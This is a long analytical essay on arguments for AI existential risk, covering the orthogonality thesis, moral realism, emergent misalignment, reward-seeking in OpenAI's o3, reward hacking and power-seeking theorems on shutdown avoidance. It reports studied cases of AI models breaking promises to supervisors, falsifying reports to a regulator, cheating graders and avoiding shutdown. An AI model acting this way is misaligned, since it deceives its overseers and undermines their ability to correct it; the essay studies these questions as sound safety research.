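The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that a bridge is about to collapse will stay off it only if they also want to avoid being hurt. If Hume was right, learning a moral truth could not change an AI's behaviour unless the AI already had a relevant desire, such as the desire to do what is right.

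Bostrom accepts that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, found the second possibility hard to rule out and the third hard to imagine. The first possibility is enough for Bostrom's purpose unless moral beliefs always override competing desires, which is a much stronger claim than that they motivate by themselves.

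Immanuel Kant came close to that stronger claim. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes Kant as holding that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If this is right, and if intelligence correlates with rationality, then an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. They would also be harder to direct, because they might judge the values people had given them to be irrational and reject them.

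Chalmers lists several ways this reasoning could fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant's "rationality" might already include morality, in which case a machine could be highly intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense. Intelligence could also constrain an agent's values without making them moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. He accepts that a system could keep values and reasoning separate in the way Hume describes, at least on a limited scale, but he doesn't find it obvious that all AIs would work this way, that humans do, or that this design would be an effective route to AI.

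This last doubt is the most useful one for a critic of the argument, because the critic can accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible and still question whether the methods that produce powerful AI would lead to one.

### Would a better reasoner find better goals?

Some moral realists who debate AI risk online think the orthogonality thesis may be true but is far from obvious. They compare ethics to mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a number, but a machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, so they ask why it would miss moral truths. They add that people learned to reason about right and wrong even though evolution shaped human minds for survival and reproduction. On this view, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, because we can also imagine a genius who rejects the theory of evolution, yet we would expect a superintelligence to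 accept it.

The comparison with mathematics has two weaknesses. First, a false belief in arithmetic eventually leads to a contradiction, which a careful reasoner can use to find the mistake, but it is not clear that a false moral belief does. An agent might remove every inconsistency from its outlook and end up no closer to the moral truth. Second, the comparison concerns only whether moral truths can be learned. Learning that 17 is prime does not make anyone want anything new, so the claim that moral truths compel those who learn them would need a separate argument.

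Realists often reply with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day, although he knows that agony feels just as bad on that day. Parfit held that this preference is irrational, and some realists infer that a superintelligence would reject it, and would reject an obsession with paperclips too. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could still be superb at prediction and planning.

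The philosopher Sharon Street worked out what such a life would be like, and Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses her version against Bostrom. Street's character, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when Tuesday comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen argues that Hortense in effect changes her goals twice a week and fights her future self, which makes her bad at instrumental reasoning by Bostrom's own standard, under which agents have reason to preserve their goals.

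That is a good objection to Bostrom's treatment of the example, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser. Hortense has a problem because her Monday self and her Tuesday self want different things, whereas a paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day and so has no such conflict to discover.

People on both sides also cite the moral record of brilliant humans. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. On the other side, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong's defence of orthogonality, contrasts humanitarians such as Darwin with the vindictive Newton, the amoral rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, and a few scientists who did real evil, including Shirō Ishii. Neither set of examples is a representative sample, and many of the scientists who fled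 Germany did so because the Nazis persecuted them as Jews. All these people also had human emotions and upbringings, so even a strong link between intelligence and decency among them might not extend to machines.

### Petersen's superethical machine

Petersen has the most developed argument that a superintelligence would tend to be ethical, and he builds it largely from claims that Bostrom accepts. He starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal. An AI told to make paperclips would need to know whether staples count, whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap at a touch, and whether an otherwise perfect clip counts if nobody could use it because all the paper and people had been turned into paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal is.

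This again raises the problem that any standard for judging final goals seems to be the real final goal. Petersen's solution is coherence, the fit among an agent's beliefs, plans and goals, which he thinks is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, for example, we can say that he has worked out more fully what he wanted from life, and it is hard to tell whether he has found a new final goal or a better means to an old one.

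Petersen argues from both coherence and identity. Some philosophers think coherence alone makes an agent moral, but he doesn't rely on this because a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible seems possible. His point about identity is that software can be copied, merged and rewritten, so an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal. It would likewise see itself as the successor of its designers. To learn its goal, an AI designed to make paperclips would ask what its designers wanted them for, and conclude that they wanted useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, it would see that her goals too had grown out of other people's. It would end up seeking a coherent set of goals that took account of everyone's, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

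The doubtful step is the one back in time, from the AI to its designers' intentions. A woman may learn that her parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm, understand their wish perfectly, and still not want to be a farmer. An AI might likewise treat its designers' intentions merely as facts about its history. The step works better for an AI that developers deliberately built to find out what people want, but then the good result depends on their design and does not come automatically with intelligence.

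Petersen finds each step of his argument plausible, but all of them together less so, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also allows an important exception for goals simple enough to program directly. He writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if engineers specified a clip's exact alloy, shape and size, and a machine with the goal of maximising the number of such clips became superintelligent.

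### One end point, a few, or many

Armstrong sets theories of ethics aside, since nobody can currently settle them by experiment, and asks what engineers could build. A cruise missile's trigger detonates even if people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would refuse. He defines "convergence" as the claim that all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. If that were true, designers with almost any other goal would fail to build a superintelligence that shared it, even if they knew about the convergence and tried everything they could think of to prevent it.

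His best argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would follow from a given decision. Suppose somebody connects an oracle to a simpler AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The simpler AI uses the oracle to find which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, and takes that option. The pair then acts like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. So anyone who believes in convergence must also believe that nobody could build an oracle, or that the oracle would refuse to help or would mislead the simpler AI. A Kantian might say that the pair is not a single rational agent and never makes a moral judgement, but that would not protect anyone from what the pair did.

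The oracle argument is valuable because the usual case for orthogonality can't by itself refute the Tall Order. The usual case relies on goal preservation, which, as Häggström admits, assumes a stable final goal. If the Tall Order is true, a goal like making paperclips can't be stable. The oracle argument doesn't assume that a superintelligence has a stable goal of its own, because a much simpler system supplies the goal.

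Armstrong pictures an AI's goals moving until they reach a stable end point. The Tall Order is the case with a single end point. Häggström adds that an AI's goal might never settle. Even the Tall Order might allow more than one end point, if the true morality left some choices open and different AIs made those choices differently.

If superintelligences all ended up with the same goal, whatever goal they started with, that would be reassuring only if the final goal were good for humans. If it weren't, choosing a different starting goal wouldn't help.

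### If the right act were to replace humanity

Häggström retells a case from Bostrom's 2014 book, which considers what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality. On this theory, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. If it were true, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are surely not that arrangement, so the machine would take us apart. If the Tall Order were also true, building a superintelligence would doom humanity because the machine was moral.

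If hedonistic utilitarianism were true but the Tall Order were not, designers might be able to choose the machine's values, and would then have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best overall. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills almost the entire accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, but humans keep a preserve such as the Milky Way.

Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction is ethically best, and that a superintelligence might reach this conclusion, perhaps without harming anyone. They would not call such an outcome a "risk". Dung says that we probably ought not to resist a morally good extinction. Chalmers says that replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad for us and for those we care about, but that there is a case that it would be good from a neutral point of view, if the value of a life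 depends on its intelligence and complexity.

On the definition used here, human extinction is an existential catastrophe no matter who causes it or why. The hedonium case therefore doesn't refute the argument, though it might change how we should feel about its conclusion. It also adds a fourth condition to the Tall Order's three. Moral truth protects humanity only if it requires the AI to leave humanity alive and free. Many moral theories would require this because they give people rights that no amount of pleasure elsewhere can override, but we can't infer from realism alone which theory is true.

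### How much does uncertainty about ethics lower the risk?

Nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true. Häggström doubts it, but thinks that a rational person should give it some probability between zero and one, though he admits that it is unclear how best to assign probabilities to such claims. He concludes that the possibility that it is true reduces the risk of catastrophe but doesn't eliminate it. He stresses that the remaining risk isn't tiny, and estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

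The size of the reduction depends on how confident one is that moral truth would protect us. In the earlier illustration, the four premises together gave a probability of 0.04. Suppose there is a 30% chance, a figure borrowed from Petersen, that every AI able to overpower humanity would automatically be ethical. Suppose also that an ethical AI would spare us, and that the other figures would otherwise stay the same. The probability then falls to 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028. To bring it below one in a thousand by this route alone, someone would have to be more than 97.5% sure that moral truth would protect us.

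## What goals would a superintelligence be likely to have?

If intelligence doesn't reliably bring good goals, a superintelligence's goals will depend mostly on how people build it. The goal premise is that there is a substantial probability that an uncontrolled AI able to overpower humanity would give human survival and freedom too little weight. The orthogonality thesis implies only that such an AI is possible, so the claim about its probability needs a separate argument.

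### Counting the possible goals

One argument for a high probability is the small-target argument mentioned earlier. Hardly any possible goals involve keeping people alive and free, so unless something steers an AI towards those few, it will probably end up with one of the others.

A related argument is that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen gives the example of a shopper, who may care about price, safety, beauty, sustainability and much else. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how well a product meets each one or how much each should count. People are also unaware of many of their values until something violates them. King Midas forgot that he needed to eat when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Heylighen also retells Yudkowsky's example of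 an AI that aims to make people happy and measures happiness by counting smiles. The easiest way to get a high count is to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces.

A toy calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features define a goal, and that the goal is acceptable only if all 20 are right. Then one goal in 2^20, or about one in a million, is acceptable. Each further feature halves that share, so the more complicated human values are, the less likely a goal seems to be acceptable.

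But the share of possible goals that are acceptable equals the probability of getting an acceptable one only if every goal is equally likely. If an acceptable goal has 20 required features, and training gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 90% per feature, it is about 12%. The number of possible goals is the same in both cases, and only the reliability of training differs. Complexity still matters, because a goal with more features requires more reliable training.

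Nor does an AI have to get everything right to be safe, as with the one that slightly overvalues green tea. If only two of the 20 features concerned human survival and freedom, training that was 90% reliable would get both right 81% of the time. (This may be too generous, since "freedom" is itself hard to define. It presumably includes the freedom to make some bad choices, and perhaps to switch the AI off.)

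The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this style of reasoning in a 2024 essay, *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. They were mainly disputing the claim that advanced AI would probably pretend to have good goals in order to gain power later, but their objection applies more widely. They pointed out that a similar argument would "prove" that neural networks can't learn. A network trained to read handwritten digits could label 10,000 new images in 10^10,000 ways, all compatible with a perfect score on the training images, and only one of these is entirely correct. A labelling picked at random would get about a tenth of the images right, but real networks get more than 99% right. Training strongly favours some patterns over others, so counting the alternatives is almost no help in predicting which one it will produce.

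Belrose and Pope are right about the counting, but their objection has less force against the more modest worry that several goals may fit the training equally well, and that training may favour one the developers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a famous case in which researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right through the level instead. Running right was a simple habit that happened to earn the reward, so it was hardly a random draw from all possible goals. The goal premise therefore depends on which goals training tends to favour, and judging that requires evidence about training.

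### Does the reward determine the goal?

Dung draws on evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Developers supply the rule that assigns the rewards. Dung argues that they can train a system to excel at earning rewards under almost any such rule. Exceptions include rules that give rewards so rarely that the system hardly ever receives one.

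Dung's evidence includes game-playing programs, which often find a loophole that lets them collect points without playing the game as intended, for instance by moving in circles forever. This behaviour is pointless but highly skilled. Dung treats the reward as the counterpart of a final goal and skill at earning it as the counterpart of intelligence, and concludes that the two are independent in reinforcement learning. He adds that this also applies to commercial language models, because their developers train them by reinforcement learning on human feedback.

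This is mainly evidence for orthogonality, and it is stronger than a thought experiment because it concerns methods that engineers use. It also gives some support to the goal premise by showing how easily a reward can fail to serve its purpose. Heylighen connects such loopholes with Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Schools judged by test scores teach to the test, and an AI trained on whatever its developers can measure may likewise end up pursuing the measure instead of what it was meant to track. But Dung acknowledges that his argument leaves open how hard it would be to deliberately give an advanced AI good goals.

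He also mentions limits to the argument for orthogonality. Only some rewards may be able to produce broad real-world ability, and the argument may not extend to systems trained in other ways. One philosopher has argued that systems trained purely on labelled examples can't have goals at all.

The coin-chasing experiment suggests that a system's reward doesn't always determine its goal. Dung thinks it seems to if, as he assumes, saying that a system has a goal only describes a pattern in its behaviour. But the agent's pattern was to run right, even though it was rewarded for getting the coin. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model can reliably earn reward without representing it. So knowing whether a reward is good or flawed isn't enough to tell whether the resulting goal will be good or bad.

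### Do morality and intelligence develop together?

Railton conjectures that moral sensitivity and general intelligence share a common root. This is compatible with orthogonality but counts against the goal premise. It also implies that damaging a model's moral behaviour should damage its general ability too, which experiments can test, at least on present systems.

Heylighen goes further and denies that intelligence and values can be separated in any realistic mind. One of his arguments is that an intelligent agent needs values to filter its options. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are 30^60 (roughly 4 × 10^88) possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Life offers many more options, and an agent has to ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would get lost among the possibilities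 because it would lack the rich set of values that tells people what is relevant.

Chess is an awkward example for him, however, because computers have beaten the best human players for decades by discarding most moves according to one standard, the chance of winning. They need a way to tell which moves matter, but it doesn't have to come from human values. Real-world problems are much harder to search than chess, and a single-minded agent might well be worse at them than a flexible one. But his argument doesn't show that a useful filter has to include concern for people.

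Heylighen also argues that a language model learns people's values along with their knowledge, because it is first trained to predict what people wrote. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". He says that if a user asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material is zero, even if it has learned a technique that would make this feasible.

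Zero is too confident, but this is a serious objection to the goal premise because it gives a specific reason why AI built from human writing would start out much closer to human values than a random possible mind would. One weakness is that human writing also includes the words of fraudsters and tyrants and many stories about murderous robots, so a model learns how they talk too. Another is that predicting text is only the first stage of training. Heylighen himself warns that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes, and that selecting AI for usefulness tends to make it flatter its users. Researchers can test whether the values a model picks up from text survive later training.

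### Bad training that spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues ran one such test in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or power-hungry answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and this broader change in behavior did not appear. The model had apparently learned something about the character of the assistant in the original examples, as well as how to write insecure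 code.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes follow-up experiments that produced the same broad misalignment with other kinds of bad advice (harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations). The effect appeared in three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and even a very small change to a model's parameters could cause it. It differed from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, because the altered models could still refuse a directly harmful request.

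Some questions bring out much worse answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity when it read a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the pace of training, but found no convincing case where a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved in general. Both results fit Belrose and Pope's view that training follows definite tendencies, though here the tendency was for bad behaviour to spread.

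These experiments bear on the goal premise more than on orthogonality. They show that a few thousand training examples can override the values a model absorbs from human writing, which weakens Heylighen's reassurance. They also pose a problem for Railton, because the altered models still wrote fluent, coherent answers. They do reveal a connection among values themselves, since a model that learns one kind of bad conduct becomes more prone to others, and good conduct might spread in the same way.

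However, the researchers deliberately chose harmful examples, which a competent developer would try to keep out of the training data. Producing the claim that AI should rule the world is also very different from working towards that outcome, and an answer that appears a fifth of the time, to selected questions, is poor evidence of a stable final goal. The experiments also don't show whether a much more capable system's values would be as easy to change.

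### Learning to please the grader

Developers mostly train on examples that they think are good, and the usual worry is about the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's work. A model that aims to do what users want will behave identically to one that aims to do what the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

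The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, in which the grader wants one thing and someone else wants the opposite. In one version, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its choice of quotation marks follows the grader's supposed preference. They needed the conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

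To check the method, they first applied it to models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

They then examined four successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the grader's advantage over every other party grew as training went on, though the growth was clear on some tests and small or mixed on others. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against European Union law.

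A more worrying test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

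When the model believed that honesty earned the reward, its late version kept its word more often than its early version. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

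Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. The standard remedy for a wrong goal is to add training situations in which pursuing that goal scores badly, but a reward-seeking model that is good at predicting scores will behave well in those situations too.

This evidence bears on the goal premise and has little bearing on orthogonality. It does not establish that the late o3 has reward as a final goal, because the definition also covers a model that seeks approval as a means to something else. The versions had no safety training, so the o3 that the public used may have behaved differently. The effect also may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This single failed replication on another model suggests that reinforcement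 learning doesn't always make models reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 results.

### Why would such a trait spread?

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for questions like this, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It is meant to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, which explores a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

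Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind of task can be useful in at most 10 rounds, but a habit of working out what the grader wants could be useful in all 1,000. If there were only one kind of task, both habits could be useful in every round, and whichever was more common at the start would have the advantage. In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

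The reasoning explains why broad motives might beat narrow ones, but a sincere wish to help users is also a broad motive. It would earn as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader judged correctly. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when the grader scores bad work too high or good work too low. How common reward-seeking becomes should therefore depend on how often graders are wrong, which motive the model starts with, and which is easier to learn. If so, the values that Heylighen expects models to absorb from text could matter a great deal, because they would make models inclined to help from the start.

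Van der Weij and colleagues' framework is relevant to the goal premise because it may eventually let researchers predict which traits a given kind of training will favour. Researchers can't yet use it to predict what a superintelligence would want, because nobody knows what the tasks, graders and starting motives in its training would be.

### Can developers train good goals?

There is also evidence that developers can train models to behave more as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each attempt, an agent wrote up a method and trained a model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on several tests.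 The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method got zero if it left any one test unimproved. The scoring also ruled out methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they also reduced the fault in longer conversations designed to provoke it. They also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, although each human had only one attempt and the agents could try repeatedly. When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

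In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a model slightly more capable than itself, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test that covered the ten faults. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Good conduct can also spread beyond the training examples. In 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models on several other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 training steps. The model also became better at resisting prompts to play a harmful character. The gains were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training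 data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

Lowering a model's reward when a monitor detects cheating can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could remove even kinds of cheating that the monitor had not caught, though they tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

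All this lowers the probability in the goal premise, at least for faults that people know about and can measure. It is also mild evidence for orthogonality, because the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments became more honest while their measured abilities stayed about the same. If moral and general learning were tightly linked, we would expect those abilities to change along with honesty. A looser link, of the kind Railton might defend, could still appear in more capable systems.

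Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their method needs a test for each fault, so it can't help with faults that nobody has noticed. They also expect some serious faults to appear only when an AI works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow, so progress on alignment may fall behind progress on capability. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

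### When an AI could get away with it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that an AI's goals have to stay good in situations where it could successfully go rogue, which he calls "dangerous inputs". Developers can hardly create these situations as a test, because an AI that failed would really escape. This difficulty affects nearly all of the evidence above, since the models in the experiments could not have overpowered anyone. A superintelligence might be able to, and good behaviour before that point shows good goals only if an AI with bad goals would have behaved differently.

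Suppose that the chance of dangerous goals is 0.4, the illustrative figure, and that an AI with acceptable goals passes a safety test 95% of the time. An AI with dangerous goals might pass 90% of the time if it is good at working out what the testers want. After a pass, the chance of dangerous goals would then be (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.95), or about 0.39, so the developers would have learned almost nothing from the test. If an AI with dangerous goals would pass only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 0.07.

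Højmark and colleagues' method attempts the more useful kind of test. It changes what the model believes will be rewarded and checks whether its good behaviour disappears. The method would work on a superintelligence only if developers could still plant beliefs in it without it noticing.

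## Would most goals lead a superintelligence to harm humanity?

Suppose training fails, and an uncontrolled AI ends up with goals that give human survival and freedom too little weight. Having such goals doesn't by itself harm anyone. Most people don't care about the limpets on a remote Scottish rock, but the limpets are fine because nobody wants the rock. Anyone who defends the harm premise, that such an AI would probably destroy or disempower us, has to explain why it would want what we depend on.

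The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's 2012 thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones.

### The goals that most agents would share

Omohundro had reached much the same conclusion in 2008 by treating an AI as the rational agent of microeconomics. As Chin (2026) recounts in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Omohundro expected such a system to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid destruction. Nobody would have to program these drives in. Bostrom's list is similar but separates better thinking from better technology:

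| Instrumental goal | Why it would help with almost any final goal | A case where it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An AI that no longer runs can't make paperclips | The AI's only goal is to stop running |
| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will make paperclips only if it still wants them | A more powerful AI rewards it for changing |
| Better thinking | It will find better plans and make fewer mistakes | The task is due before the improvement would be ready |
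| Better technology | It can do more with the same materials | Existing tools already do the job perfectly |
| Resources | Nearly every project uses matter, energy or money | The AI's goal is to own nothing |

The exceptions don't refute Bostrom, who claimed only that these goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Later writers extended the list. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) surveys this literature and describes power-seeking as an umbrella term for efforts to gain and keep influence, including keeping one's options open.

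People could be an obstacle to a superintelligence's goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to calculate as many decimal places of pi as possible. It may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation brings the most digits, but it would destroy them once it expected that to bring more. People could threaten the AI. They are also, as Yudkowsky put it, "made out of atoms which it can use for something else", and so are their surroundings.

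Philosophers have often used the same kind of reasoning to reach happier conclusions. Sharadin cites Immanuel Kant and John Rawls as examples in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On one reading, Kant argued that people of limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so everyone has a reason to want a world where people help each other. Rawls thought that certain goods are worth wanting whatever your idea of a good life is, and used this to argue for fair institutions. Kant's argument depends on people having limited powers, however, and an AI able to overpower everyone might not need anyone's help.

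### Why keeping options open usually pays

We can predict something about an agent's behavior without knowing its goals. Suppose an AI must choose between Stop, which leads to end state A, and Continue, which lets it pick whichever it likes best of three other end states, B, C and D. Since we don't know its goals, we treat the values it places on the four states as independent random numbers from the same range. Each state is then equally likely to be the one it values most. Continue leads to three of the four, so the AI will choose it three times in four. If Continue led to 99 end states, the AI would choose it 99 times in 100.

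If A is the state of being switched off, most of these AIs will avoid shutdown, although none of them has an instinct to survive. But the result depends on several assumptions:

- **The values are independent.** If the AI regards B, C and D as versions of the same thing and values them equally, Continue wins only half the time.
- **Continuing is free.** Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If continuing costs 0.2, the AI does it about 55% of the time, and if it costs 0.3, about 45%.
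- **The AI really can have its pick.** If other people or machines choose among B, C and D, the extra end states may be worth little to it.
- **Nobody has shaped the AI's goals.** If its developers succeed in making it value A most, it will always stop.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a much more general result about Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities and each state brings a reward. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward over time as possible. Roughly, if one action leaves open copies of all the futures that another action does, plus others, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions.

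"Most" here refers to a count of reward arrangements, and the theorem doesn't require the rewards to be random. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting arrangements favour each action. In the small example, the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 can be reached through Continue. The proof is that for every arrangement that makes Stop better, swapping the rewards of A and B gives a different arrangement that makes Continue better, so the arrangements favouring Stop can never outnumber those favouring Continue.

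Turner and colleagues apply a related theorem to shutdown, which they represent as a state the agent can never leave. If an agent maximises its average reward over the very long run, avoiding that state is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

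Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and that trained systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function rather than picking one at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and the harm premise needs something like this conjecture. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

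### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to counting states by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every future available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. In the small example, replacing the shutdown state A with ten kinds of sheep-counting would cut the chance that the AI continues from 3/4 to 3/13, or about 23%.

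Thorstad offers defenders two replies, both of which create problems for their argument. They can say that a clever AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can't infer much from the number of states, including about shutdown. Or they can accept that most AIs would go to Dreamland, but then there is an easy way to make an AI retire.

Thorstad makes a related point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady might help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values of these acts would make helping her the wrong choice, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to attack her. The small-target argument about goals relies on the same faulty inference.

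An earlier theorem is closer to what the harm premise needs. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled a universe divided into regions, each with resources that an AI can use there or move elsewhere. If the AI doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip the region whenever it gains by doing so. If it cares only up to some limit, it will still take the resources when they are worth more than that limit elsewhere. Suppose the difference between the best and worst fates for the region where people live is worth 5 units to the AI. It would take our resources if it could gain 8 units by using them elsewhere, but it might leave us alone if it could gain only 3.

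Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect an AI to care so little about our region, when its designers could simply make it care a great deal.

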